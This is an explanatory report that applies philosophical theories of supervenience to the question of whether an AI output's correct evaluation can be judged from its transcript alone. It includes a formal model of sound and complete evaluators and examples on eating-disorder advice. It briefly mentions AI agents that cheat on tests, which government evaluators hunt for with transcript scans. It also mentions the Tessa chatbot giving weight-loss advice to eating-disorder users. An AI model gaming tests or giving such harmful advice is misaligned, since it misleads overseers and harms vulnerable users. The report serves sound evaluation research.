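# Local and Global Supervenience in Judging AI Outputs: When the Verdict Depends on Facts Outside the Transcript

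## What it means to judge an AI output from its transcript

To judge whether an AI system behaved well, people usually start from a written record of what it did. For a chatbot, the record is the conversation. For an agent, a system that works through a task in many steps with tools such as a browser or a command line, it is a log of instructions, actions and results. A person or another model reads the record and decides whether an output was safe, honest or helpful. Sometimes the record contains everything needed for that decision, but sometimes the right answer depends on a fact about the user, the model or the world that is missing from the record. Philosophers say that A supervenes on B when there can be no difference in A without a difference in B. If the right evaluation of an output supervenes on the record, a good enough reader can in principle work it out from the record, but otherwise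 even a perfect reader will sometimes get it wrong.

### The same answer to two people

Suppose two adults ask the same chatbot how to start fasting for sixteen hours a day. Both get the same answer: skip breakfast, eat between noon and eight, and expect the hunger to fade after a week or so. One is healthy and wants to lose a few pounds, while the other has bulimia and has not mentioned it.

This is ordinary advice for the healthy adult. According to the medical article *Intermittent fasting in the treatment of type 2 diabetes*, fasting of this kind may benefit various populations, but it generally does not suit people with eating disorders. The clinical review *From Fasting to Caloric Restriction* gives the reasons. People with bulimia may fast to compensate for a binge, restriction is a core part of anorexia, and rigid rules and long deprivation may contribute to loss of control in binge-eating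 disorder. *Intermittent fasting*, a paper on the risks for patients, reports that studies of fasting and disordered eating have found starkly different results, with younger and more female groups faring worse than middle-aged ones. The example requires only that the answer be acceptable for one of these two people and bad for the other.

It is realistic that the user does not mention bulimia. *Food Noise & False Safety* (Pucci, Hemendinger and colleagues, 2026) points out that people with eating disorders often under-report their symptoms and may even mislead a chatbot to stay anonymous. Others do not see their goals as symptoms. If the user had written "I have bulimia", the two conversations would differ and an attentive reader could tell them apart.

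The *transcript* is the record of an exchange that the evaluator reads: instructions, messages, outputs and, for agents, logged tool calls and visible reasoning. The *situation* is the output together with every fact, inside or outside the transcript, that could affect how it should be judged. An *evaluator* is any person, model or procedure that judges an output using information about the situation. Its *view* is the part of the situation it receives. The *verdict* is the correct evaluation under a stated standard, so an evaluator's judgment is wrong if it differs from the verdict.

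The two fasters are *twin cases* because their transcripts are the same but the correct verdicts differ. An evaluator that reads only the transcript gets the same input both times, so unless it answers at random, it gives the same judgment and is wrong in one of the two cases.

Whether the two conversations get different verdicts depends on the standard. The verdicts differ if the standard is whether the advice is safe for the person who receives it. If the standard is whether the answer was a reasonable reply to what the user had typed, both conversations get the same verdict and are no longer twin cases. Two people who disagree about whether the chatbot did anything wrong may have different standards in mind.

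### What transcripts contain and who reads them

*Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) lists what chat and agent logs contain. A chat log has the user's messages, the operator's standing instructions and the model's replies, usually with metadata such as timestamps and token counts. An agent log also has tool calls and their outputs, terminal commands and error messages.

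A transcript may also include the model's reasoning, though evaluators cannot count on having it. In *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026) had access only to summaries of the reasoning of two commercial models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5.

Dubois and colleagues also advise analysts to learn the context behind a log before they interpret it. For an agent, this context is the scoring design, the token limit and the available tools. For a chat, it is whether the users knew they were being recorded and which safety filters were running. Much of this context may not appear in the transcript, so analysts already treat the transcript as insufficient for answering some of their questions.

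The readers fall into roughly three groups. Some are human raters, often specialists. In the study by Pucci and colleagues, a clinician reviewed 268 pairs of prompts and responses on food and dieting, from a suite of 11,712 prompts. Pucci and colleagues report that up to about 30% of responses to neutral requests were unsafe. A neutral request might be a question about what to eat today, with no mention of illness. To call the answer unsafe, a rater has to imagine a person who might read it, because the transcript doesn't describe one.

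When there are too many transcripts for people to read, models judge most of them. Safety evaluation depends almost entirely on model judges, according to *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026). For example, in *Safer for Whom?*, Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026) gave three models 17 versions of each of 97 questions from an eating-disorder forum. Claude graded the nearly 5,000 responses for seven kinds of harm, and a clinician checked 90 of them.

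That check also shows how easily raters can end up seeing different material. The judge model read the original post, the user's message and the response, while the clinician read only the response. The two gave the same rating in 74% of cases. They agreed least on whether a response helped to conceal symptoms or left a stereotype about eating disorders unchallenged, and Wang and colleagues say these problems are often implicit in the question. They take the low agreement as a sign that the judge is less reliable on these points. That may be so, but some of the disagreement could come from the clinician not seeing the questions.

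The last group is evaluation institutes that read agent logs. In one case study, the UK AI Security Institute examined 6,390 transcripts from nine models, each of which attempted 71 hacking exercises ten times. Many transcripts ran to more than 10,000 words. Staff read a sample of the failed attempts, used a program to measure the length and make-up of the transcripts, and then ran keyword searches and model-based scans. The scans covered single messages rather than whole transcripts. CAISI's *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations* describes similar work in the US government, where staff built AI tools to find agents that cheat on tests.

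### Four kinds of fact outside the transcript

In the fasting pair, the same advice suits one user and harms the other because they differ physically and mentally. Winecoff and Klyman (2025), in *From Symptoms to Systems*, interviewed 15 clinicians, researchers and advocates about eating disorders and listed generalized health advice first among the risks from generative AI.

Consequences matter when the standard covers what happens after the output. In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) define the safety of advice by how safe it is for the individual "when acted upon". If two healthy people receive the fasting plan, one might give it up by Wednesday while the other follows it and faints on a staircase.

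Whether a false statement is a lie or an honest mistake depends on what the model believed. Suppose a chatbot tells a user that long fasts carry no risk for people on insulin. The statement is false, but it is a lie only if the model believed it was false. Transcript readers tend to avoid the question of what the model believed. *Reasoning Consistency Scanning* (2026), for example, describes a model-based scanner that compares an agent's visible reasoning with its final answer and is instructed not to make claims about the agent's internal processes.

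The deployment setting is where the output takes effect, and weight-loss tips that would be acceptable on a fitness site can be dangerous on a service for people with eating disorders. Winecoff and Klyman describe how this happened with Tessa, a chatbot that the US National Eating Disorders Association ran for such users. The technology provider replaced Tessa's prewritten replies with a generative model without the association's knowledge, and Tessa began to give weight-loss advice. Morris (2023), in *National Eating Disorder Association shuts down A.I. chatbot*, reported that the association withdrew Tessa in May 2023, less than a week after announcing a plan to replace humans with the chatbot. The transcript includes the setting if it contains operator instructions that name the service, but often a rater sees only the question and the reply.

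### Three reasons why a judgment goes wrong

The evaluator may not see the deciding fact, as in the fasting pair. Or the evaluator may see it but lack the skill, time or computing power to use it. Or the standard may be unsettled, leaving no agreed verdict to compare the judgment with. These failures can look alike from outside, but they need different remedies.

When an evaluator lacks the skill to interpret a transcript, it is easy to mistake the problem for a lack of facts in the transcript. Wang and colleagues paraphrase one forum question as "So close to my UGW. How can I lose 20 lbs in a month?" UGW stands for "ultimate goal weight", a phrase from pro-anorexia forums. The warning is in the transcript, so an evaluator that misses it has failed to understand the text.

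Alloula and colleagues tested 13 judge models on prompts that contained recent slang or referred to recent events. A short explanation of the unfamiliar term raised the judges' average F1 score, a combined measure of false alarms and misses, by 0.06. The explanation supplied general knowledge that the judges lacked. No twin cases were involved, because a slang term usually means the same thing whoever sends the prompt. When the instructions gave a new definition of safety that differed from the one the judges had learned in training, the same judges mostly failed to follow it.

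The length of a transcript has a similar effect. Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues (2026), in *Transect*, describe a single run in which an agent attempting a machine-learning research project launched 79 sub-agents and generated about 13 million tokens. They use the term "observability envelope" for what evaluators can reliably see or infer from an evaluation, and argue that it is narrowing as transcripts grow. Longer transcripts may record more of the facts and still be too long for anyone to read in full.

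A case from Liao and colleagues is harder to classify. A user asks whether melatonin is safe for a 10-year-old, and the AI replies that it generally is and suggests trying it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5, acting as judge, found a violation when given only the rule against regulated advice, but found none when given the whole ruleset, which included that rule.

Six judge models contradicted themselves in this way on roughly 10 to 30% of scenarios with two rules, and on 40 to 80% with 57 rules. Missing facts cannot explain this, because the exchange was the same both times. Training the judge and rewriting the rules each reduced the contradictions, so Liao and colleagues conclude that weak reasoning and badly specified rules both contribute. They add that their ruleset, a simplified version of OpenAI's published specification for its models, has no "ground truth" to check a judgment against.

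Evaluators who know every fact and reason well can still disagree if the standard is unsettled. Alloula and colleagues give the example of a request about alcohol, which counts as unsafe in many Arabic-speaking countries and as harmless elsewhere. If everyone agrees to apply the norms of the user's country, the standard is settled, and the user's country becomes a fact that the transcript may or may not contain. Some disagreements about standards turn into questions about missing facts in this way, though surely not all.

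If an evaluator had unlimited time and skill and applied an undisputed standard, any mistakes it still made would come from facts it could not see. Supervenience concerns this idealised evaluator, and the rest of this report is mainly about missing facts. It discusses skill and standards where we cannot separate their effects from those of missing facts using the available evidence.

### One text, many events

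The word "transcript" can mean an event or a text. The UK AI Security Institute used it in the first sense, counting one transcript per attempt at a task, so 6,390 attempts made 6,390 transcripts, even if two of them had matched word for word. In the second sense, a transcript is a string of words, and the same string can occur many times. The institute's data contain a lot of near-repetition. About 30% of one model's transcripts were some 800 messages long, and in those, 95% of the model's own messages were variants of a single refusal sentence. Pilditch and colleagues make a related distinction between a "sample", which is a task with its prompt and set-up, and an "epoch", which is one attempt at it.

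Twin cases require "transcript" to mean the text, not the dated event. A dated event happens only once, so if the transcript were the event, no two situations could share one, and the verdict would trivially supervene on the transcript. That would not help an evaluator, who works from the text and cannot infer the rest of the event from it.

Timestamps don't change this, even though two real logs will rarely agree to the second. Supervenience concerns what could be the case, and the two fasters could have sent their question at the same moment. From a timestamp, the evaluator learns when the question was sent, but nothing about whether the person asking has bulimia.

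## Local, regional and global supervenience

In the fasting example, it matters whether both users exist or one is only imagined, and how much of the world around a conversation must match before the verdicts must match too. Philosophers have separate definitions of supervenience for these cases, most of them from work on ethics and the mind since the 1980s.

### A banknote and its perfect forgery

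A forged dollar bill that matches a genuine one molecule for molecule has the same colours, weight and smell. But only the genuine bill is money, because the US government printed it and a criminal printed the forgery.

The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science uses a dollar bill to explain why some properties need a wider base than others. The shapes on the paper supervene locally on the arrangement of ink, since nobody can change the shapes without changing that arrangement. Being a dollar supervenes only on a larger set of facts, including who printed the bill and where.

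Shape and weight are *intrinsic* properties, which a thing has because of how it is in itself. Being a dollar is *extrinsic* because it depends partly on the bill's relations to other things. *In Defense of Global Supervenience* (Paull and Sider 1992) borrows a test from the philosopher David Lewis, under which a property is intrinsic if it can never differ between duplicates. The paper explains "duplicate" through examples, such as indistinguishable marbles, but doesn't define it. This makes the test slightly circular, though it sorts the clear cases well enough. A thing can lose an intrinsic property. For example, a fingernail's length is intrinsic, but cutting the nail changes it.

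An AI output's word count, its language and the presence of the word "insulin" are like the shapes printed on a banknote, in that any exact copy has them too. Whether the text is safe for the person reading it is more like whether the note is money, because it also depends on facts outside the text.

For AI outputs, "local" covers the whole transcript, not just the reply. An operator's instruction is extrinsic to the reply that follows it but is part of the transcript, so a verdict that depends on the instruction can still supervene locally.

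### Two real users, or one real and one imagined

A is the set of properties said to supervene, and B is the base. For AI outputs, A contains the verdicts under one fixed standard, and B contains all properties of the transcript's text. The items compared are outputs, each a particular reply to a particular user.

Philosophers explain the "can" in "there can be no difference" using possible worlds, which are complete ways everything could be. The actual world is one of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience* (2005) gives two definitions of supervenience for individual things, both from the philosopher Jaegwon Kim.

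*Weak individual supervenience*: for any world w and any x and y in w, if x and y have the same B-properties in w, they have the same A-properties in w. Write T(x, w) for the transcript of output x in world w, and V(x, w) for the verdict on it. The weak claim about AI outputs is then:

∀w ∀x, y ∈ w: T(x, w) = T(y, w) → V(x, w) = V(y, w)

In words, no single world contains two outputs with the same transcript and different verdicts.

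*Strong individual supervenience* of A-properties on B-properties holds when, for any worlds w₁ and w₂, any x in w₁ and any y in w₂, if x has the same B-properties in w₁ as y has in w₂, then x has the same A-properties in w₁ as y has in w₂.

∀w₁, w₂ ∀x ∈ w₁ ∀y ∈ w₂: T(x, w₁) = T(y, w₂) → V(x, w₁) = V(y, w₂)

For AI outputs, this means that a given transcript comes with the same verdict wherever it could occur.

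If both fasters are real, they refute the weak claim, because the actual world contains them both. They also refute the strong claim, which includes the case where w₁ and w₂ are the same world. If only the healthy user exists, there could still have been a user with bulimia who typed the same question and got the same answer. This pair refutes the strong claim but not the weak one, because the two users are in different worlds and the weak claim compares outputs only within a world.

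Some verdicts supervene weakly but not strongly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of asserting something true. Suppose two chatbots are judged on accuracy, and both state that Canberra is the capital of Australia. In any one world they are both right or both wrong, but in a world where the Australians had chosen Sydney, the same statement would be false. A fact-checker who knows the capital can grade the answer without knowing anything about the user, because the deciding fact is the same for everyone in a given world.

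Most facts about users are not like this. In *Weak and Global Supervenience Are Strong*, Moyer (2008) argues that weak supervenience usually holds only where strong supervenience does too. His argument uses a recombination principle, which holds that for any two things in any two worlds, some world contains duplicates of both. The principle also applies to larger parts of the world, such as a user together with their body and conversation. The imagined user with bulimia is merely possible, so by herself she refutes only the strong claim. But by recombination, some world contains duplicates of both her and the healthy user, along with their conversations, and that world refutes the weak claim too.

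The argument fails for properties that depend on what the whole world contains. Moyer's example is being the tallest person in the world, and a similar case for chatbots would be giving an answer at least as long as any other chatbot's. Within one world, two answers with the same text either both hold this record or both lack it. In another world, where some chatbot gives a longer answer, the same text does not hold the record. No single world can contain two record-holding answers of different lengths, because the shorter one would not be a record. Few safety standards concern records of this kind.

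A search of real logs can refute local supervenience but can't establish it, because an evaluator who finds no identical transcripts with different verdicts may have found no identical transcripts at all. Both definitions are about all worlds, and which worlds to include is a choice. Philosophers often include every possible world, or every world that obeys the laws of nature. Someone who runs a clinic's chatbot might include only worlds in which a doctor has checked every user and the check works. In those worlds no one with bulimia gets the fasting answer, so the fasting case is no longer a counterexample.

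There is another way to write strong supervenience, and it comes closer to what people want from a grading rubric:

□∀x ∀F∈A [Fx → ∃G∈B (Gx ∧ □∀y (Gy → Fy))]

The box means "necessarily". If an output has the verdict F, then its text has some base property G, and anything with G must have F.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this definition requires more than the earlier one. Suppose a rubric has two items, "gives a dose" and "concerns a child", and an answer breaks the rules exactly when both apply. The verdict supervenes on the two items, but neither item alone guarantees a violation. The two definitions of strong supervenience are equivalent if the base also contains every property built from its members with "and", "or", "not" and quantifiers such as "some" and "all".

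### Twin Earth and the guernicas

The best-known twin argument comes from Hilary Putnam's *The Meaning of "Meaning"* (1975). Putnam imagines a planet, Twin Earth, that is almost exactly like Earth. The liquid its inhabitants call "water" looks and tastes like water, but it is a different compound, XYZ. He sets the story in 1750, when nobody on either planet knows the chemistry. A speaker on Earth and his double on Twin Earth are alike inside, including in what passes through their minds. Yet "water" refers to H₂O when the Earth speaker uses it and to XYZ when his double does. If both pointed at a glass of XYZ and said "that is water", only the double would be right.

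Putnam concludes that what is in a speaker's head does not settle what the speaker's words mean. His two planets are in the same universe, so the case counts against weak supervenience as well as strong. (Human bodies contain a lot of water, so the two men can't be exact duplicates. Philosophers usually ignore this, since another substance would serve as well.)

The argument also works against theories that nobody has written yet. If meaning reduced to brain states, it would have to supervene on them, so one pair of twins is enough to defeat every such reduction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as a general strategy and adds that critics can always deny that the twins are possible. That is a fair challenge to Putnam, whose example needs a liquid that behaves like water without being water. It is much harder to raise against the fasters, because they are two ordinary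 people, each with a phone. Their case counts against any checklist of textual features offered as a full account of whether advice is safe for its recipient.

Kendall Walton's "Categories of Art" (1970) argues against the view that a critic should judge a painting only by what is visible in it and ignore where it came from. Walton imagines a society that has no painting but has an art form called guernicas. Each guernica has the colours and shapes of Picasso's *Guernica* but is moulded in relief, some with jagged surfaces and others with rolling ones. In that society, Picasso's canvas would count as a perfectly flat guernica.

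People used to paintings take the flatness for granted, notice the figures, and find the picture violent and full of movement. People used to guernicas would notice the flatness instead, take the figures for granted, and might find the same object cold or dull. The visible features are the same for both audiences, so those features alone can't determine which audience is right.

Walton argues that a work has the aesthetic qualities people perceive when they see it in the correct category. Which category is correct depends partly on how well the work fits it and how good the work looks in it, and partly on historical facts about what the artist intended and which categories the artist's society recognised. Walton still thinks a critic has to look at the painting, but also that the critic must know what kind of thing it is.

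On this view, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience and Mind*, an object's aesthetic features supervene on its intrinsic properties together with certain external ones. Not everyone agrees, and it remains controversial whether a perfect copy of an El Greco is as beautiful as the original.

Judgments of AI outputs can also depend on something like Walton's categories. A page of threats may be good dialogue in a thriller but a crime in a letter to an ex-wife. The category is in the transcript if the user mentions the thriller, but not if the user asks only for the page.

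### Regional supervenience

Whether a banknote is genuine depends on the printing works and the authority behind it, but surely not on distant facts such as the weather on Neptune. Terence Horgan proposed in 1982 that supervenience claims could compare regions of space and time, which can be larger than one object and smaller than a world. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Supervenience* gives a weak and a strong version of regional supervenience.

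*Strong regional supervenience*: for any worlds w₁ and w₂, any region r₁ in w₁ and any region r₂ in w₂, if r₁ and r₂ are exactly alike in every intrinsic B-respect, they are exactly alike in every intrinsic A-respect. The weak version compares only regions of the same world. With ≈ for "exactly alike in", the strong version is:

∀w₁, w₂ ∀r₁ ∈ w₁ ∀r₂ ∈ w₂: r₁ ≈ᴮ r₂ → r₁ ≈ᴬ r₂

For AI outputs, what matters is the verdict on the output inside the region. Let R(x, w) be the transcript of output x together with some limited part of the world around it, such as the user's body and medical history. The claim is then that outputs with matching regions have matching verdicts:

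∀w₁, w₂ ∀x ∈ w₁ ∀y ∈ w₂: R(x, w₁) ≈ᴮ R(y, w₂) → V(x, w₁) = V(y, w₂)

The fasters do not refute this claim, because one region contains a person with bulimia and the other does not. A different pair of users might still refute it if their bodies match and something further away affects the verdict.

Even a simple property can need a large region to settle it. Moyer works out which region settles whether a woman has a brother. It has to include her life back to her conception, her parents' lives from birth, and the lives of any sons they had. Moyer calls such properties "local" because some region of space and time settles them, but this report calls them regional. For a banknote, the region has to go back to the day of printing. If a standard for AI outputs covers consequences, the region also has to include what happens after the output. Whether a limited region is ever enough for a realistic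 standard is a separate question.

### Global supervenience

The largest possible region is the whole world. *Global supervenience* holds when any two worlds with the same world-wide pattern of B-properties also have the same world-wide pattern of A-properties.

∀w₁, w₂: w₁ ≈ᴮ w₂ → w₁ ≈ᴬ w₂

B now has to include the text and every other fact that could bear on a verdict, such as the users' health, the models' internal workings and what happened afterwards. If two worlds match in all these facts, the outputs in them get the same verdicts.

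Many philosophers accept the principle, stated in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience in Ethics*, that two possible actions can't differ ethically without some natural difference between them. R. M. Hare, who brought the word "supervenience" into ethics in 1952, used the example of St Francis. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience and Determination* quotes him as denying that another man could have behaved exactly as St Francis did, "placed exactly in the same circumstances", and differed only in not being good. Hare therefore included the circumstances among the facts that goodness supervenes on, while the claim that two identical transcripts must deserve the same verdict leaves them out.

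The phrase "world-wide pattern" turned out to be vague. Philosophers now usually explain it with mappings that pair each thing in one world with exactly one thing in the other. A mapping preserves the B-properties if it always pairs things with the same B-properties. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists three versions of global supervenience, and Oron Shagrir and Karen Bennett each formulated the intermediate one:

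- Weak global supervenience: if some mapping between two worlds preserves B, then some mapping between them preserves A.
- Intermediate global supervenience: if some mapping preserves B, then at least one mapping preserves both A and B.
- Strong global supervenience: every mapping that preserves B also preserves A.

The weak version requires very little. Suppose two worlds match in every base fact, and each has one healthy user who fasts and one user with bulimia. Both worlds must contain the same number of unsafe answers, but the unsafe answers can differ. The advice could be unsafe for the user with bulimia in one world and for the healthy user in the other.

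The intermediate version rules that out but still allows an odd kind of world, in which two outputs match in every base property but only one is safe. When such a world is compared with itself, the mapping that pairs everything with itself preserves both the base properties and the verdicts, which is enough to satisfy the intermediate version. The strong version forbids such a world because the mapping that swaps the two outputs preserves the base properties but not the verdicts.

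Shagrir and Bennett both argue that only strong global supervenience guarantees that the pattern of base facts determines the pattern of the facts that supervene on them. An evaluator wants to know which outputs are unsafe, not just how many, so from here on this report uses "global supervenience" to mean the strong version.

### One atom far away

Kim thought that global supervenience allowed too much. In one version of his objection, Saturn's rings contain one extra molecule. In the version Paull and Sider quote, one hydrogen atom in deep space is slightly out of place. A world with that difference is not an exact physical match for the actual world, so global supervenience places no direct limit on how else the two may differ. The other world could contain no minds. Applied to verdicts, the objection is that moving one atom near a distant star could make every safe answer unsafe.

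Paull and Sider first reply that strong individual supervenience has the same problem. It requires only that exact physical duplicates match mentally, so it places no direct limit on a man who differs from George Bush by one atom in the brain. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses a similar example, in which two men differ only in that one is wearing aftershave. If the objection worked, it would defeat every form of supervenience, including the one Kim preferred.

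Their main reply uses a principle of isolation, on which any part of any world has a duplicate that exists alone in some other world. The parts of the two worlds that exclude the stray atom match physically. Suppose that a region in one of these parts contains minds because of its own intrinsic nature, while the matching region in the other contains none. By isolation, there is a world that consists only of a duplicate of the first region and another that consists only of a duplicate of the second. Those worlds match physically but differ mentally, which global supervenience forbids, so Kim's imagined world is impossible.

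If there are no such regions, then having a mind really does depend on where that atom is, which would be bizarre but would still be dependence. Paull and Sider invent a property to illustrate this. Something has a "schmind" if it has two legs and the universe contains no more than a zillion atoms. Schminds depend only on physical facts, but if the universe contains exactly a zillion atoms, adding one more would remove every schmind.

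The same reasoning applies to verdicts. We can imagine a world that is like ours except for one distant atom, but in which the fasting advice is safe for the user with bulimia. We then isolate the region of each world that contains the user, the conversation and all its effects on her health. If that region settles whether the advice is safe, isolation produces a contradiction, so the imagined world is impossible.

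This seems to be a good defence of global supervenience, but it relies on more than that thesis. Paull and Sider say that people can dismiss the strange cases because they have a rough grasp of what mental properties depend on. People who dismiss the strange verdict likewise rely on a rough idea of what makes diet advice dangerous.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similarity-based version of supervenience, on which things that differ little in their B-properties also differ little in their A-properties. Neither this version nor the ordinary one implies the other. A single digit can turn a normal dose into a fatal one, so two nearly identical transcripts may deserve opposite verdicts even if each transcript fully determines its own verdict. An evaluator who grades a new answer by its resemblance to old ones needs the similarity-based version, which ordinary supervenience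 doesn't guarantee.

### Adding relations to the base

Strong individual supervenience implies global supervenience. If each thing's base properties fix its verdict, then the pattern of base properties across a world fixes the pattern of verdicts. The reverse does not always hold. An early attempt by Bradford Petrie to show this described two worlds that broke the strong claim and did not by themselves break the global one. Paull and Sider object that there are many more worlds, and that some of them might break the global claim after all. They offer a replacement:

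Mx =df Px ∧ ∃y Qy

A thing has M if it has P and something somewhere has Q. For example, let P be the property of being an output that contains a certain password, and Q the property of being an account that the password opens. An output then has M if it leaks a working password.

M is defined using only P and Q, so two worlds with the same pattern of P and Q must have the same pattern of M. This means M supervenes globally on P and Q. But suppose one world has an output containing the password and one account that the password opens, while another world has the same output and no account. The two outputs match in P and Q, since both contain the password and neither is an account. Only the first leaks a working password, so M does not supervene strongly on P and Q.

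The difference disappears if the base also includes relational properties, such as existing in the same world as an account that the password opens. Only one of the outputs has this property, so they no longer match. The philosopher James Klagge took this to show that the example fails. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sides with Paull and Sider, who stipulated that the base contains only P and Q.

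Robert Stalnaker proved in 1996 that strong global and strong individual supervenience coincide if the base contains every relational property that can be built from its members. The proof uses the fact that a full list of an output's relational properties amounts to a description of its entire world with that output's place marked. If two outputs have the same full list, some mapping between their worlds preserves the base and pairs one output with the other. Strong global supervenience requires this mapping to also preserve verdicts, so the two outputs get the same verdict. Moyer extends the result to cases in which the base and the supervening set contain relations as well as properties.

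The two forms also coincide if the base and the supervening properties are all intrinsic, as Shagrir, Bennett and Moyer argue in different ways. They differ only if the supervening properties include extrinsic ones that the base leaves out. When someone judges advice from its text alone, its safety for the reader is such a property. Adding relations to the base restores supervenience for each output, but the base then contains facts about everything the output is related to.

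### What a supervenience claim leaves out

A supervenience claim states which things vary together, but not why. A circle's area supervenes on its radius and its radius on its area, but they can't each explain the other. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science points out that the truth of 2 + 2 = 4 supervenes on whether Sara is wearing a black T-shirt, because the sum can't vary. If a safety standard were so lax that every possible output passed, its verdicts would supervene on the transcript for the same reason, and on any unrelated fact as well. The philosopher Simon Blackburn wrote that "supervenience is usually quite uninteresting by itself" and that the interesting part is why it holds.

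In the fasting case, the user's bulimia explains why the advice is dangerous. Someone could instead add the user's account number to the base. If each account belonged to one person whose health never changed, the account number and the transcript together might determine the verdict in every relevant world, but the number would not explain the danger.

Supervenience also does not provide a way to find the base facts or to derive a verdict from them. Moyer describes supervenience as the claim that one set of properties is a function of another, and such a function can exist even if nobody can write it down. The verdict on the fasting advice may be a function of the transcript and the user's health, but accepting this gives an evaluator no way to learn that the user has bulimia.

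## What an evaluator with a partial view can guarantee

An evaluator that can't find out whether a user has bulimia still has to decide whether to approve the fasting answer. It may approve dangerous advice or deny a healthy adult ordinary advice. A small mathematical model shows when an evaluator can avoid both mistakes, and what it has to give up when it can't.

### Situations, views and approvals

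Let W be the set of situations that could arise, and let v(w) be the input the evaluator receives in situation w, called its view of w. For an evaluator that reads only transcripts, v(w) is the text of the transcript. Let P be the set of situations in W with a positive verdict under one fixed standard. An evaluator is a rule e that takes an input and either approves the output or withholds approval.

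A *sound* evaluator never approves an output whose correct verdict is negative:

∀w ∈ W: e(v(w)) = approve → w ∈ P

A *complete* evaluator approves every output whose correct verdict is positive:

∀w ∈ W: w ∈ P → e(v(w)) = approve

Either property is easy to get alone. An evaluator that withholds everything is sound, and one that approves everything is complete.

A *same-view set* contains all the situations in W that would give the evaluator identical input, so every situation in W is in exactly one same-view set. The two fasters are in the same set if the evaluator reads only the transcript, and in different sets if it also receives an accurate medical history.

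A sound and complete evaluator exists exactly when every same-view set lies either wholly inside P or wholly outside it. The proof has two halves:

- Suppose e is sound and complete, and w₁ and w₂ give the same input. If w₁ is acceptable, completeness means that e approves it. Since e gets the same input from w₂, it approves that too, and soundness then means that w₂ is acceptable. The same argument works with w₁ and w₂ swapped, so the two situations have the same verdict.
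- Suppose every same-view set is wholly inside or wholly outside P. Let e approve an input exactly when the situations that produce it are in P. This rule approves all the acceptable situations and no others.

In symbols, the condition is:

∀w₁, w₂ ∈ W: v(w₁) = v(w₂) → (w₁ ∈ P ↔ w₂ ∈ P)

This condition is strong individual supervenience with the evaluator's view as the base. If the view is only the transcript, the condition is local supervenience, and one pair of twin cases is enough to violate it. If the view also includes some of the user's surroundings, the condition is regional supervenience.

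The proof applies to any evaluator, human or machine, however clever, even if its rule would take too long to run in practice. It also applies to evaluators that decide partly at random. To be sound, such an evaluator would have to approve the fasting answer with probability 0 when the user has bulimia, and to be complete, it would have to approve with probability 1 when the user is healthy. But it receives the same input in both cases, so it must approve with the same probability.

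### The most permissive sound evaluator

When the condition fails, an evaluator can still be sound by withholding approval from some good answers. It withholds approval from the fewest if it approves an input exactly when every situation in the same-view set is acceptable. This rule is sound, and no sound evaluator can approve more. Approving an input means approving every situation that produces it, so if a sound evaluator approves an input, all of those situations must be acceptable, and the rule approves it too.

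An evaluator with a partial view can be both sound and useful only if every case in at least one same-view set is acceptable. Otherwise, it can stay sound only by approving nothing.

Completeness matters more than soundness for some evaluators, such as a first filter that must not reject any good answers before a doctor reads them. The strictest complete evaluator approves an input when at least one situation in the same-view set is acceptable. It approves the fasting answer, because one of the people who might have asked is healthy.

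The computer scientist Zdzisław Pawlak described the same two boundaries in his theory of rough sets, which deals with objects that look alike in the available data. Suppose a hospital records only temperature and blood pressure, and two patients have the same readings but only one has a certain disease. No rule based on those records can pick out exactly the patients with the disease. Pawlak (1997) replaces such a concept with two precise ones. The lower approximation contains the objects that surely belong to the concept, and the upper approximation contains those that possibly belong. The boundary region contains the objects that are in the upper approximation but not the lower. If the concept is "acceptable output", the most permissive sound evaluator approves the lower approximation and the strictest complete evaluator approves the upper one. The two evaluators agree on every output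 exactly when the boundary region is empty, which is the supervenience condition.

*Agreeing to Disagree* (Aumann, 1976) uses a similar structure to define knowledge. It divides the possible states of the world into cells, and a person learns only which cell contains the true state. The person knows a claim if it is true in every state in that cell, so being 99.9% sure is not enough. An evaluator that approves only uniformly acceptable sets therefore approves an output exactly when it knows, in this sense, that the output is acceptable.

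Aumann's model also covers two evaluators with different views. Suppose both read the transcript, but one also reads the user's prescriptions and the other reads the user's blood tests. If they share what they read, they can rule out every situation that either could rule out alone. Their joint same-view sets are smaller, so together they may be able to approve answers that neither could alone.

They may gain much less by sharing only their conclusions. Aumann proved that if two people start with the same probabilities, and their updated probabilities for an event are common knowledge, those probabilities must be equal. (Something is common knowledge if both people know it, both know that the other knows it, and so on without end.) In his example, two people consider every possible bias of a coin equally likely, and each tosses it once in private. One sees heads and puts the chance of heads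 next time at 2/3, while the other sees tails and puts it at 1/3. When they hear each other's numbers, each can work out what the other saw, and both move to 1/2.

Evaluators can sometimes work out each other's facts by sharing probability estimates, but not always. Suppose a chatbot tells a user that two unlabelled bottles hold the same medicine. Each bottle is equally likely to hold either of two medicines. One evaluator knows what is in the first bottle, and the other knows what is in the second. Each puts the chance that the chatbot is right at 50%, and hearing the other's estimate doesn't change their own. If they told each other what was in the bottles, they would know whether the chatbot was right. A panel of judges that averages its scores can miss the answer in the same way.

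### Which situations count as possible

A proof of soundness covers only the situations in W. If the clinic whose doctor checks every user leaves out of W the situations where the doctor misses a condition, a sound evaluator there can approve the fasting answer, provided nothing else makes it dangerous. If the doctor then misses a case of bulimia, the evaluator approves dangerous advice while still following its rule, because that case was mistakenly left out of W.

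Adding even one situation to W, however unlikely, can turn an approval into a refusal but never the reverse, because a sound evaluator approves an output only if it is acceptable in every situation in the same-view set. If W contains every imaginable situation, it includes one in which a man has decided to jump off a roof if a chatbot tells him the capital of Australia. Someone could invent a similar situation for any answer, so no same-view set would be uniformly acceptable, and the only sound evaluator would approve nothing.

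A claim that an evaluator is sound therefore means little until someone says which situations it covers. The clinic might claim that the evaluator is sound for adults whom a doctor has examined in the past year, provided the examination was accurate. Other people can then dispute whether the examination was accurate.

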